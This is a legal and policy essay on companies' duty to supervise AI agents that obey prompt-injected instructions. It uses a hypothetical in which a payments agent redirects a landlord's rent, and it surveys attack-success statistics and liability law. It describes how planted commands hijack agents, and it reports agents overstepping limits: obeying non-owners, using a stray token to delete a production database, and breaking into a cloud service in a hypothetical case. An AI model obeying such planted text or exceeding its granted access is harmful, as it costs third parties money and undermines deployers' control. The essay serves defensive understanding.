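# Companies' duties to supervise AI agents that repeatedly follow untrusted instructions

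## How agents come to follow untrusted instructions

An AI agent is a system, built around a language model, that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools. It can search files, send e-mail, change records and make payments. Companies now give agents work that employees used to do, and much of that work is reading what outsiders send in. Some outsiders plant commands in their e-mails, documents and web pages, and an agent sometimes carries out such a command as if the company had given it. Security researchers call planting these commands prompt injection.

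An employer may be legally liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. It may also be at fault itself for supervising a worker carelessly, or for keeping one on after it should have known he was unfit. It is unsettled how far these rules apply to a company that uses software in place of a worker. The answer depends partly on facts about the technology, including why agents follow instructions from strangers and how often they do so.

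### The agent and the people around it

The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product. The deployer is the company that uses the agent in its own business, and the user is whoever gives the agent its tasks, usually someone on the deployer's staff. Everyone else is a third party, including the customers whose money the agent handles, the people who write to it, and the attacker. Third parties may send the agent information and requests, but they have no authority to direct it, so a command from one of them is an untrusted instruction.

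A hypothetical property manager collects rent from tenants and passes it on to landlords. It has replaced its payments clerks with an agent that reads 40,000 messages a month, can change landlords' bank details, and pays out the rent. One message has an attachment containing a command to change one landlord's bank details. The agent makes the change, and $18,000 of the landlord's money goes to a stranger. The property manager is the deployer. The landlord is a third party who had no say in the choice of agent and bears the loss unless someone reimburses them.

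Agents do not reliably refuse instructions from people who have no authority to direct them. *Agents of Chaos* presents eleven case studies in which researchers stress-tested agents with impersonation, social engineering and planted text. Agents complied with people who were not their owners, in some cases giving them access that the owners had never intended. These case studies show that the failure occurs but cannot establish how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and needed only one example of each.

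### Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

A language model takes in a single sequence of text and produces a continuation. When it runs an agent, software assembles that sequence from the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the tools return, such as the body of an e-mail or the contents of an attachment. Commands and data therefore reach the model as one stream. The continuation may be a sentence for the user or a call to a tool, for instance one that changes a bank account.

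Older software often avoids this problem by design. A programmer can pass a customer's name to a database in a separate slot, and the database will never execute the contents of that slot, whatever an attacker writes there. A language model has no such slot. Developers mark where the user's words end and a document begins, but those marks are part of the same stream of text, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. This training makes the model less likely to obey a planted command but does not rule it out, as a fixed rule would.

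A developer also cannot simply train the model to ignore every request it finds in a message, because acting on some of those requests is the agent's job. Landlords, for example, do write to change their bank details. Whether a request is proper depends on who sent it and what that person may ask for, and the text may not establish either. A payments clerk faces the same difficulty with a forged letter but can telephone the landlord to check, whereas an agent does so only if someone has built that step into its work.

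The best evidence on how such failures happen comes from *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that tests agents on long computing tasks. Step-by-step records show that OpenAI's GPT-5 often treated planted commands as legitimate preconditions of the task and carried them out alongside its assigned work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs that contained an attack, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would usually have found nothing wrong. Labeling each piece of outside text with its origin reduced how often all five tested models followed planted commands, but did not stop them from doing so. This is what one would expect if the models had learned to tell commands from data, but only imperfectly.

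The damage then depends on what the agent can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the developer's safety tests of that model, states that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed. The attacker need not pick a victim, because the same e-mail can go to a thousand inboxes and work on every agent that summarises it. Anthropic also writes that an attacker who gains influence over an agent that operates a web browser can exploit anything the agent can do, from filling in forms to downloading files. In the property manager's case, the dangerous combination was reading attachments and changing bank details. An agent that could only sort mail could have processed the same attachment without causing the $18,000 loss.

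### Mistakes and misuse

In a prompt injection, the user asks for something innocent, and the harmful command comes from someone with no authority to give the agent tasks. Two other problems look similar to the landlord. The agent might make a mistake, such as misreading a digit and paying the rent into the wrong account. Or an employee of the property manager, who does have authority to give the agent tasks, might misuse it by telling it to send the rent to his own account.

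The separation matters because a model can be good at refusing malicious users but bad at resisting planted instructions, or the reverse. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Claude Haiku 5.5, a fast, low-cost model, refused about 82.6% of harmful requests when operating a computer, a higher rate than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Yet Haiku 5.5 resisted planted commands less well than either on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those tested, but matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the card. A deployer who knows only how often a model refuses malicious users therefore knows little about how it will handle instructions planted in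 an attachment.

Definitions of prompt injection vary. OpenAI calls it direct when a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and indirect when the command is in material that a tool supplies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, about 75 times the rate. The property manager's case is indirect, and the rates that follow are for indirect attacks.

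### How often current agents obey

Developers report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts in which the agent follows the untrusted instruction or the share of test scenarios in which it does so at least once in a stated number of attempts. The rate varies greatly with where the agent works (code, software tools, a graphical screen or a browser), the number of attempts, and the safeguards around the model.

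Gray Swan built its benchmark with the British and American government institutes for AI testing and with several developers. It covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the company selected from public competitions because they had worked on many models. All of them aim at irreversible harm, including unintended payments. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, though with Anthropic's standard blocking filters on. Anthropic reports these chances that an attacker finds a working attack:

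| Model | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's weakness was in operating a graphical screen, where its rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in using software tools. The way the property manager's agent connects to the ledger therefore matters, because using a direct software connection resembles the tool-use tests, while clicking through an accounting program resembles the graphical-screen tests, where the model did worst.

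These numbers are low, but Anthropic notes that the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, which competitors wrote against other models. A model can resist known attacks and still fall to new ones. Gray Swan therefore also runs an automated attacker called Shade, which it trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then used against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With probes that inspect incoming text for planted commands, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 18 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, only 0.3% of attempts succeeded without the probes, with at least one success in 7 scenarios.

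Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with every further attempt. That reasoning is fair for a thief who writes to one property manager with no prior contact, but it is less reassuring when thousands of companies run the same agent product, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

In OpenAI's indirect tests, 3.77% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.32% and 2.94% against its sister models, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic points out that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability that a company using the model will suffer a breach. They also cannot be used to rank these models against Claude, because the two developers used different attacks.

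The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, tested as a browser agent, followed untrusted instructions in none of 129 scenarios. That result is good evidence about the scenarios tested but weaker evidence about others. The same article notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 describes browser attacks, first produced against the older Opus 4.7, that still succeed against more recent models when the additional safeguards are off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of the company's alignment tests that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

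### How a low rate grows

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small and there are few attempts, this is nearly *n* times *p*, so ten attempts carry almost ten times the risk of one.

If one in 10,000 of the property manager's 40,000 monthly messages carried a planted command, the agent would face four attempts a month, or 48 a year. At Fable 5.1's benchmark failure rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one failure within the year is about 5%. At the 3.77% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, it is about 84%. These figures are only illustrative, because the number of planted commands is a guess and the test attacks may be more or less effective than those the company would meet. But they show why a manager cannot treat "0.1%" or "under 4%" as the chance of a failure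 within a year.

Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. For Opus 5, the formula turns a 0.4% rate for one attempt into 5.8% after 15, but Gray Swan measured 4.8%. The gap was much wider for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against it on a graphical screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The formula predicts that an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Applying the formula to an average across scenarios overstates the effect of repetition, because attacks succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and fail in others no matter how often they are repeated. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

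This unevenness offers a company little reassurance, because the company does not know in advance whether its own set-up will resist untrusted instructions. A command that has worked once is also likely to work again on the same agent. An attacker who notices that the $18,000 has arrived has good reason to send the attachment again with another landlord's name in it.

### Older models and real incidents

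The system cards describe the newest models from the developers that test most. Nguyen and colleagues tested a broader, older set of models. They planted 56 different attacks in the files and messages that agents would come across during 40 tasks, such as repairing programs, managing files and setting up servers. Nineteen models produced 41,824 attack trajectories (complete records of one agent working through one task that contains an attack), 26,220 of them without any defence. A second language model judged each record and counted an attack as successful only if the planted text changed what the agent did, not if the agent merely noticed or quoted it.

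Without defences, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across the models, or 15.4% when measured by an automatic check for physical traces such as a stolen file or an altered password. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The lowest, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs cut short by a spending limit, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of robustness. Every model refused outright in 1% of runs or fewer. More capable models were not necessarily safer. GPT-5 followed the untrusted instructions in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Attacks also succeeded in tasks that were themselves about security, including about half of a selected group of attacks in one such task.

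The 19.6% average and Fable 5.1's 0.1% can both be right, because they come from different models and conditions. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and several were small or years old. All of them ran in a simple research program that gave the model free use of a command line. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 previously successful attacks in two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a well-built agent on a current model, and a better guide for a company that chose an old model because it was already installed or a small one because it was cheap. A business with 40,000 messages to process has good reason to consider price. Pogorelec notes that Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than its predecessor on requests of ordinary length. It held up about as well as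 Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers but did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical screen.

Real incidents are harder to find than successful tests. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks the main security risks in software, published a new list for language models on August 4, 2026. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row. But Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP argues that because security teams fight injection hard, fewer clean cases reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk".

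That explanation is plausible, though it is also the one we would expect from people who work on the problem. At least two others fit the record. Attackers may still find ordinary fraud easier, since a forged e-mail to a human clerk requires no knowledge of AI. Or failures may go unrecognised. A company that finds $18,000 missing may blame a clerical error or a stolen password, and it has little reason to report the loss to a database of AI incidents. OWASP's definition is also broad, covering input from legitimate users as well as strangers. The ranking reflects what informed practitioners fear and does not give a rate of loss that an insurer or a court could use.

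Whichever account is right, OWASP advises companies to assume that the model will at some point fail to keep instructions apart from data, and to limit in advance what the model may do and what its output can reach. OWASP also moved "excessive agency", meaning that an agent has more functions, permissions or independence than its work requires, from sixth place to third on its list. Under that approach, the property manager would first ask why a single agent could read a stranger's attachment, change a landlord's bank details and release the money without any check in between.

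### What the landlord would have to prove

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a landlord who sues the property manager for negligence must prove four things. The first is that the manager owed the landlord a duty to take reasonable care. The second is that the manager breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonable company would have done in the circumstances. The third is that the breach caused the loss, meaning that proper care would probably have prevented it. The fourth is that the landlord suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. The missing $18,000 is the damage, and the parties would dispute the other three elements.

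## Deciding whether the company owes a duty to supervise

If one of the property manager's former clerks had opened the attachment and changed the bank details, the landlord could have sued the company for the clerk's wrong or for its own careless supervision. Courts developed both kinds of claim for human workers. A company that has replaced its clerks with an agent can argue that neither kind fits software, and it would be partly right.

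### How an employer answers for its staff

An employer can be vicariously liable without being at fault. The claimant must show that the worker was an employee, that the worker committed a tort (a civil wrong, such as negligence or fraud), and that the tort was closely enough connected with the job. Suppose the clerk skipped a telephone call to the landlord that any careful clerk would have made. He was negligent while doing his job, so the company owes the $18,000 even if it trained and supervised him well. If the forgery would have fooled a careful clerk too, he committed no tort, and the company is not vicariously liable.

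An employer can also avoid vicarious liability if the wrongdoing is not connected closely enough with the employee's job. An internal auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll records of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company rather than doing his employer's business.

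The other route depends on what the employer itself did. The American Law Institute publishes summaries of American common law, called Restatements, which courts often follow. Section 7.05 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* makes a principal liable for harm its agent causes if the harm results from the principal's negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling that agent. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another and under the other's control. The general rule is that nobody has to protect strangers from a third person, but section 41 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm* makes exceptions for certain relationships, including that of an employer with an employee whose job gives them the opportunity to do harm.

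Claimants tend to need to rely on a duty to supervise when vicarious liability fails. If a clerk stole from landlords for private reasons unrelated to his work, the company might still be liable for leaving him in charge of bank details after an earlier theft. However, the claimant has more to prove, because they must show what the company did wrong.

### Putting an agent in the clerk's place

On a strict reading, a company is not vicariously liable when an AI agent replaces a clerk, because the agent is not an employee and cannot commit a tort. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement of Agency excludes computer programs from the legal meaning of "agent" and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics,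 officials and company representatives. They agreed that AI agents are not legal persons and briefly considered whether agency law could still make someone liable for what the agents do, then turned to contract and negligence instead.

This would give the property manager a windfall, because the company paid for every careless transfer its clerks made but would pay for an agent's transfers only when a landlord could prove that the company itself had been careless.

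In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue against this result. They hold that, in general, nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. They start from cases in which liability depends on what the defendant actually thought. An American public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because a rule stricter on speakers would frighten people out of speaking. Ayres and Balkin reason that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened, so courts can judge its conduct by an external standard and hold the people and companies that use it responsible.

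Ayres and Balkin would set that standard to match the one for a human doing the same work. This is reasonable care for most work, but the highest care the law demands for a fiduciary, who must put a client's interests first. They also apply the doctrine of negligent supervision to AI programs, so a company may be liable for using one that nobody has properly trained and regulated.

Under their approach, a court considering the missing rent would ask whether a careful clerk would have redirected a landlord's money because of instructions in an attachment. A careful clerk would not, so the company pays. The comparison with a human clerk matters because, if the court asked what a reasonable AI agent would have done, the company could cite published failure rates and argue that every agent on the market sometimes obeys a planted command. The standard of care would then fall to whatever level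 the technology had reached.

Ayres and Balkin propose what the law should be and report no decision that adopts their rule. They also drop the comparison with staff in one example. When a language model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, they compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research and check sources as a journalist does. The same objection could apply to comparing an agent with a clerk, since the agent does the clerk's work by quite different means. Their point about the level of the duty holds despite this objection, but it no longer depends on the agent being like an employee.

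Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, reaches a similar conclusion from incentives. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he asks why anyone would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI were cheaper and also freed the employer from liability for mistakes. His examples rest on different legal rules. A company is vicariously liable for its writers and is a party to contracts made by representatives it authorised, while a doctor is liable for his own malpractice. But the incentive to replace people with AI is the same in each case. It would exist even if agents made fewer mistakes than clerks, because a company has reason to choose whichever harms its clients less only if it pays for the mistakes of both.

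Most writers on this point cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to request the discount before the flight. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

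Schneier and *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI defences, both say Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That wording comes from the tribunal member's decision, where he was summarising Air Canada's vaguer argument that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. He called this a remarkable submission and rejected it.

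The tribunal applied ordinary negligence law. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a customer. That duty required the airline to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and it had not done so. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website rather than as an employee, and did not ask who had supervised it. The decision helps the landlord, who is also a customer with a purely financial loss. But a small-claims decision binds no other court, and the chatbot had only given wrong information, not followed a command planted by a stranger. Schneier describes the case as potential precedent for a duty of care over chatbots, and it supports little more than that.

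### What California's AB 316 removes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, so it covers deployers as well as developers. The bill added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective January 1, 2026.

Under subdivision (c), the defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and offer evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The earlier version of the bill had no such clause. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that claimants would still have to establish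 every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. The Senate floor analysis, *AB 316* (California Legislature, 2025), records amendments of September 2, 2025 that clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence.

The statute takes little away from defendants. The committee knew of none who had won with the argument the statute bars, and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. The statute also doesn't create a duty. In California, the duty comes from the much older section 1714(a), which makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person.

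California's bar on arguing that an AI agent acted by itself matters even less in a case of prompt injection. An agent that obeyed a stranger's command did not act by itself, so the property manager has no need for that defense. The manager would instead argue that a thief caused the loss, that the developer sold a model unable to tell a command from a document, and that nobody could have foreseen the attachment. Subdivision (c) allows all these arguments. The foreseeability argument looks weak once developers publish the rates at which their agents fail. Blaming the developer may not help much either, because Californian defendants who share the fault for an economic loss are jointly liable for all of it. The landlord could collect the full $18,000 from the manager and leave the manager to pursue the others.

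### Whether software can do wrong

A more technical objection is that many American courts allow a claim for negligent supervision only if the supervised worker committed a tort. Since software cannot commit one, a claim under that name could fail at the outset, however careless the company was.

A court could avoid this by following Ayres and Balkin and treating the agent's conduct as wrongful whenever the same conduct would be wrongful in a person. That would extend the doctrine, and some judges would leave the extension to the legislature. It would be simpler to drop the comparison with staff. According to the same comment in the Restatement of Agency, a malfunctioning program has the same legal consequences for its user as any other malfunctioning instrument, even if neither designer nor user anticipated the malfunction. A company that operates a crane must take reasonable care in choosing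 it, setting it up and watching it work. The landlord can likewise allege that the property manager gave a program the power to redirect rent, let strangers' messages reach it, and required no confirmation before it sent the money. The landlord can make these allegations without showing that the agent is a person or did anything wrong.

This reply is persuasive, and it makes the analogy with employees unnecessary for most purposes. The court will look at the same permissions, checks and warnings whether the landlord alleges careless supervision of a worker or careless use of a tool.

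If the company has been careful, vicarious liability would still make it pay for a careless transfer, whereas ordinary negligence would leave the landlord to bear the loss. The old staffing arrangements remain useful as evidence, though. If the company's clerks had to telephone before changing a landlord's bank details, the company already knew of the precaution and what it cost, and would have to explain why it dropped the call when it installed the agent.

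Some other claims do fail because an agent has no human mind. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws are poorly equipped for agents. The main federal statute applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and perhaps nobody at the company intended what the agent did. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, relays a broader warning from Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston that, under current law, nobody may be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

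Claims that depend on knowledge raise a similar problem. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which IMDA discusses, two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The Singapore court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the code, and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader, seeing the price, would have recognised a mistake. The majority's test suits programs that follow fixed rules but is hard to apply to an agent whose choices no programmer considered. Negligence avoids this problem because it depends on what the company should have done, not on what anyone intended.

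### Strangers and purely financial losses

Even a careless company is liable only to people it owed a duty. IMDA's working group tested this on a hypothetical case in which Alice tells her personal assistant agent to enrol her in a popular class at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into the service's computers. It causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers then suffer identity theft.

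The group generally agreed that this sort of harm was foreseeable, but it was troubled by proximity, meaning how close and direct the relationship is between the careless person and the person hurt. The company that built Alice's assistant had no dealings with the cloud service or its customers, so a duty to them might amount to a duty to the world at large, which courts are reluctant to recognise. One possible answer was that companies intend these products for use at scale and already have to patch them when they prove unsafe. Some members added that a company with more control over an agent should have the agent's potential victims in mind. The group did not settle where such a duty would stop.

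Proximity is much easier to establish for the landlord, whose relationship with the property manager is very close. The manager knows who the landlord is, holds the landlord's money and assigned the agent to pay it out.

A separate difficulty is that courts in England and the United States usually refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, partly because one careless act can cost an unlimited number of people money. Section 41 of the Restatement of Torts is of limited help with such loss, since its volume covers physical and emotional harm. The main exception is for defendants who have taken on responsibility for someone's financial interests. In *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994), the House of Lords held that agents who managed underwriting for investors at Lloyd's of London owed them a duty of care in tort as well as under contract. A property manager who collects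 rent for a landlord is in much the same position.

American states differ on this. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court declined to recognise a borrower's negligence claim against his lender in a dispute that arose from their loan contract. A Californian landlord might similarly have to sue on the management contract alone. The claim would change more in form than in substance, because a contract to manage property normally requires reasonable care too.

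### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

The property manager did not train the model and cannot change how it reads an attachment. Why should the company be responsible for a weakness that only the developer can fix?

IMDA's working group approached the question by listing what each company in the chain controls. It separated the company that trains the model from the one that builds the agent product, since these are often different firms. The entries that bear most on planted commands are these:

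| Actor | What it controls | What it does not control | Errors it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in guardrails | How others prompt, adjust and use the model | Weak filters or security, faulty training data |
| Builder of the agent product | Choice of tools, access controls, features for human approval | How the deployer uses the product, quality of the deployer's data | Flawed design, weak security |
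| Deployer | What the agent may read, change or delete; extra guardrails; human oversight | Flaws in the product's design, outages of outside tools | Using the agent for the wrong job, failing to monitor or test it periodically |
| Person using the agent | Instructions, reliance on results, approval at set points | Flaws in the product's design, outages of outside tools | Skipping a check that the company requires |

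The working group called the list a starting guide and did not adopt it as a final position, but the list still answers much of the objection. The developer was responsible for reducing the model's tendency to obey planted commands, while the deployer decided to let one agent read strangers' attachments, change bank details and pay out rent. Similarly, an employer does not shape a clerk's character or schooling but does decide what access the clerk has to the bank account.

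An incident in April 2026 shows how much an agent's access can matter. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent had a problem with its credentials, found a token in an unrelated file and used it, though no outsider had planted a command. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token allowed deletion and the cloud platform required no second confirmation. Several companies could be responsible, whether for the model's behaviour, the stray token or the missing confirmation.

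How responsibility is divided depends on the product. A manager that builds its own agent also takes on the builder's responsibilities. If it buys a finished product with no setting to require approval for changes to bank details, it can adjust less, but it still chose the product and the job. IMDA's group generally thought that a company with insufficient safeguards in its own area of control would fall below the standard of care, and that for deployers this could include the choice of task. Some members expected developers to deal with general risks and deployers with the risks of a particular use. Others replied that developers have the most control over their models and should do more at the source.

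Contracts between these companies do not necessarily change what the landlord can recover. A developer may disclaim responsibility for unexpected actions, and the group worried that firms with more bargaining power would use such disclaimers to push risk down the chain. But a contract generally binds only its parties. The landlord never accepted the developer's terms, so the manager cannot use them against the landlord. The terms may still prevent the manager from recovering its own loss from the developer.

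### Liability without fault

Reasonable care will not stop every failure. The most resistant models still sometimes follow a planted command, and IMDA's group accepted that an incident could happen even if every company in the chain had been careful. Under negligence law, the victim would then bear the loss. Strict liability would make a company bear it whether or not anyone was at fault.

The group considered making a defined set of companies liable together. The victim could claim against any of them, and the companies would share the cost afterwards. Alternatively, one company would pay first and recover from the rest. Supporters argued that this would spare victims the expense of tracing a fault through training, product design and deployment, and would encourage companies to define their products more narrowly and protect them better. Some members found a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher*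 (1868), in which a landowner was held liable without negligence after water escaped from his reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Others doubted that an agent is dangerous in the same sense as a reservoir.

Opponents worried that open-ended liability could drive firms out of useful markets, because harm from agents may spread widely and unpredictably. They also objected that strict liability would treat companies that invested in testing and guardrails the same as those that did not.

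The second concern seems overstated. Companies would still have a financial reason to be careful, because a careful company would cause fewer losses and so pay for fewer. The first concern is stronger for a general assistant such as Alice's than for an agent that pays rent, because a payment agent can directly lose at most the money it can move. The group mentioned narrower schemes, including a cap on damages, strict liability only for high-risk uses, and legal presumptions that would shift part of the burden of proof. A limited scheme for agents that move clients' money would be easier to defend than a general one.

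The European Union holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive extends this liability to software, including AI systems. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A court may presume a defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability merely because an outsider, such as an attacker who exploited a security flaw, contributed to the harm.

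The directive would still do little for the property manager's clients. It compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional use, but not for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy by itself. Liability also falls on manufacturers and others in the supply chain, and a deployer is liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product. National law still governs claims against ordinary deployers.

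Proposals in the American Congress also focus on developers. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Stanciuc notes that existing law does not settle whether the developer or the deployer is to blame. The Hawley-Murphy bill would largely leave that question open for a misdirected payment.

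### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, discussed responsibility for what AI agents do at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. Several AI companies had by then disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), a radio station's repost of an article from the news site Townhall, quotes him at length. Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own". He said audit trails later showed that in many of these incidents the agents had carried out instructions they were given. He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

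The comparison to a hammer works well when a company tells its agent to do something harmful. It works less well for the missing rent, because the audit trail would show an instruction written by a thief. Ferguson's position therefore rules out the agent as the culprit, but it doesn't settle whether responsibility falls on the thief or on the company that left the agent within his reach.

Ferguson's remarks are also not law. Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision supports them. In *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, Nair (August 2026) counted at least 13 FTC actions over AI since September 2024, all about deceptive marketing. The FTC's focus may be changing. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports from late September that it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, partly over the controls on their agents. He also reads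 Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails as a practical requirement for companies to log who authorised each task and with what permissions. That is a reasonable prediction of what an investigator would request, though Ferguson announced no such rule. In any case, a private claimant cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the landlord would have to rely on contract or tort.

### The landlord and the tenant

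The landlord may not need to prove carelessness. The property manager collected the rent and owes it to the landlord, and paying a stranger does not normally discharge a debt. The manager might reply that the landlord carelessly made the fraud possible, for instance by letting a thief into the landlord's e-mail account. American courts have faced this argument in disputes between businesses where people, rather than AI agents, sent the redirected payments. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer sent more than $700,000 to a fraudster who had taken over the seller's e-mail. The federal appeals court sent the case back to determine which side had been better placed to prevent the loss. If the landlord did nothing wrong and the manager's agent read the attachment, that test favours the landlord.

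If the contract makes the company liable only for negligence, as management contracts often do, the landlord must show that the company failed to take reasonable care in supervising the agent. There is little doubt that the company owed this care. The contract would normally require it, English law would probably add a parallel duty in tort, and Ayres and Balkin would demand the highest standard if the company is a fiduciary. The company could still dispute whether its safeguards were good enough.

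A tenant is in a weaker position. Suppose the same agent obeys another planted command and sends a tenant's bank details and a copy of the tenant's passport to a stranger. The tenant's lease is with the landlord, so the tenant has no contract with the property manager and needs a duty that doesn't depend on one. There is a good argument that the company owes such a duty, because it collected the tenant's records, unlike those of the strangers in Alice's case, and chose to let its agent read them.

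Courts disagree about whether a company that collects personal data owes a duty of care to protect it from hackers. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that an employer that required staff to provide personal data and stored it on an internet-connected system had to take reasonable care to protect it. The court allowed the claim although the losses were financial. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), an English judge dismissed a customer's negligence claim against a retailer that hackers had attacked, because data protection legislation already imposed duties on the retailer and because distress alone is not damage for which negligence law compensates.

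If a court extended vicarious liability to software, the tenant might have a stronger claim than the staff of Morrisons had. Their claim failed because the auditor was pursuing a grudge. An agent that leaks a record while working through the company's mail has no private purpose, so the leak would be hard to separate from that work. But no court has to extend liability this way, and the tenant may have no financial loss to claim unless someone misuses the passport or the bank details. In many places the tenant will have a better claim under data protection statutes, which place duties directly on the company that holds the records.

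## Checking which written rules require supervision

A court hearing the landlord's negligence claim will decide, after the loss, what supervision would have been reasonable. Some written rules set supervision requirements in advance, and a regulator can enforce them even when nobody has lost money. Each rule covers only certain companies or kinds of work, and most predate AI agents, so the property manager has to work out which ones apply to it.

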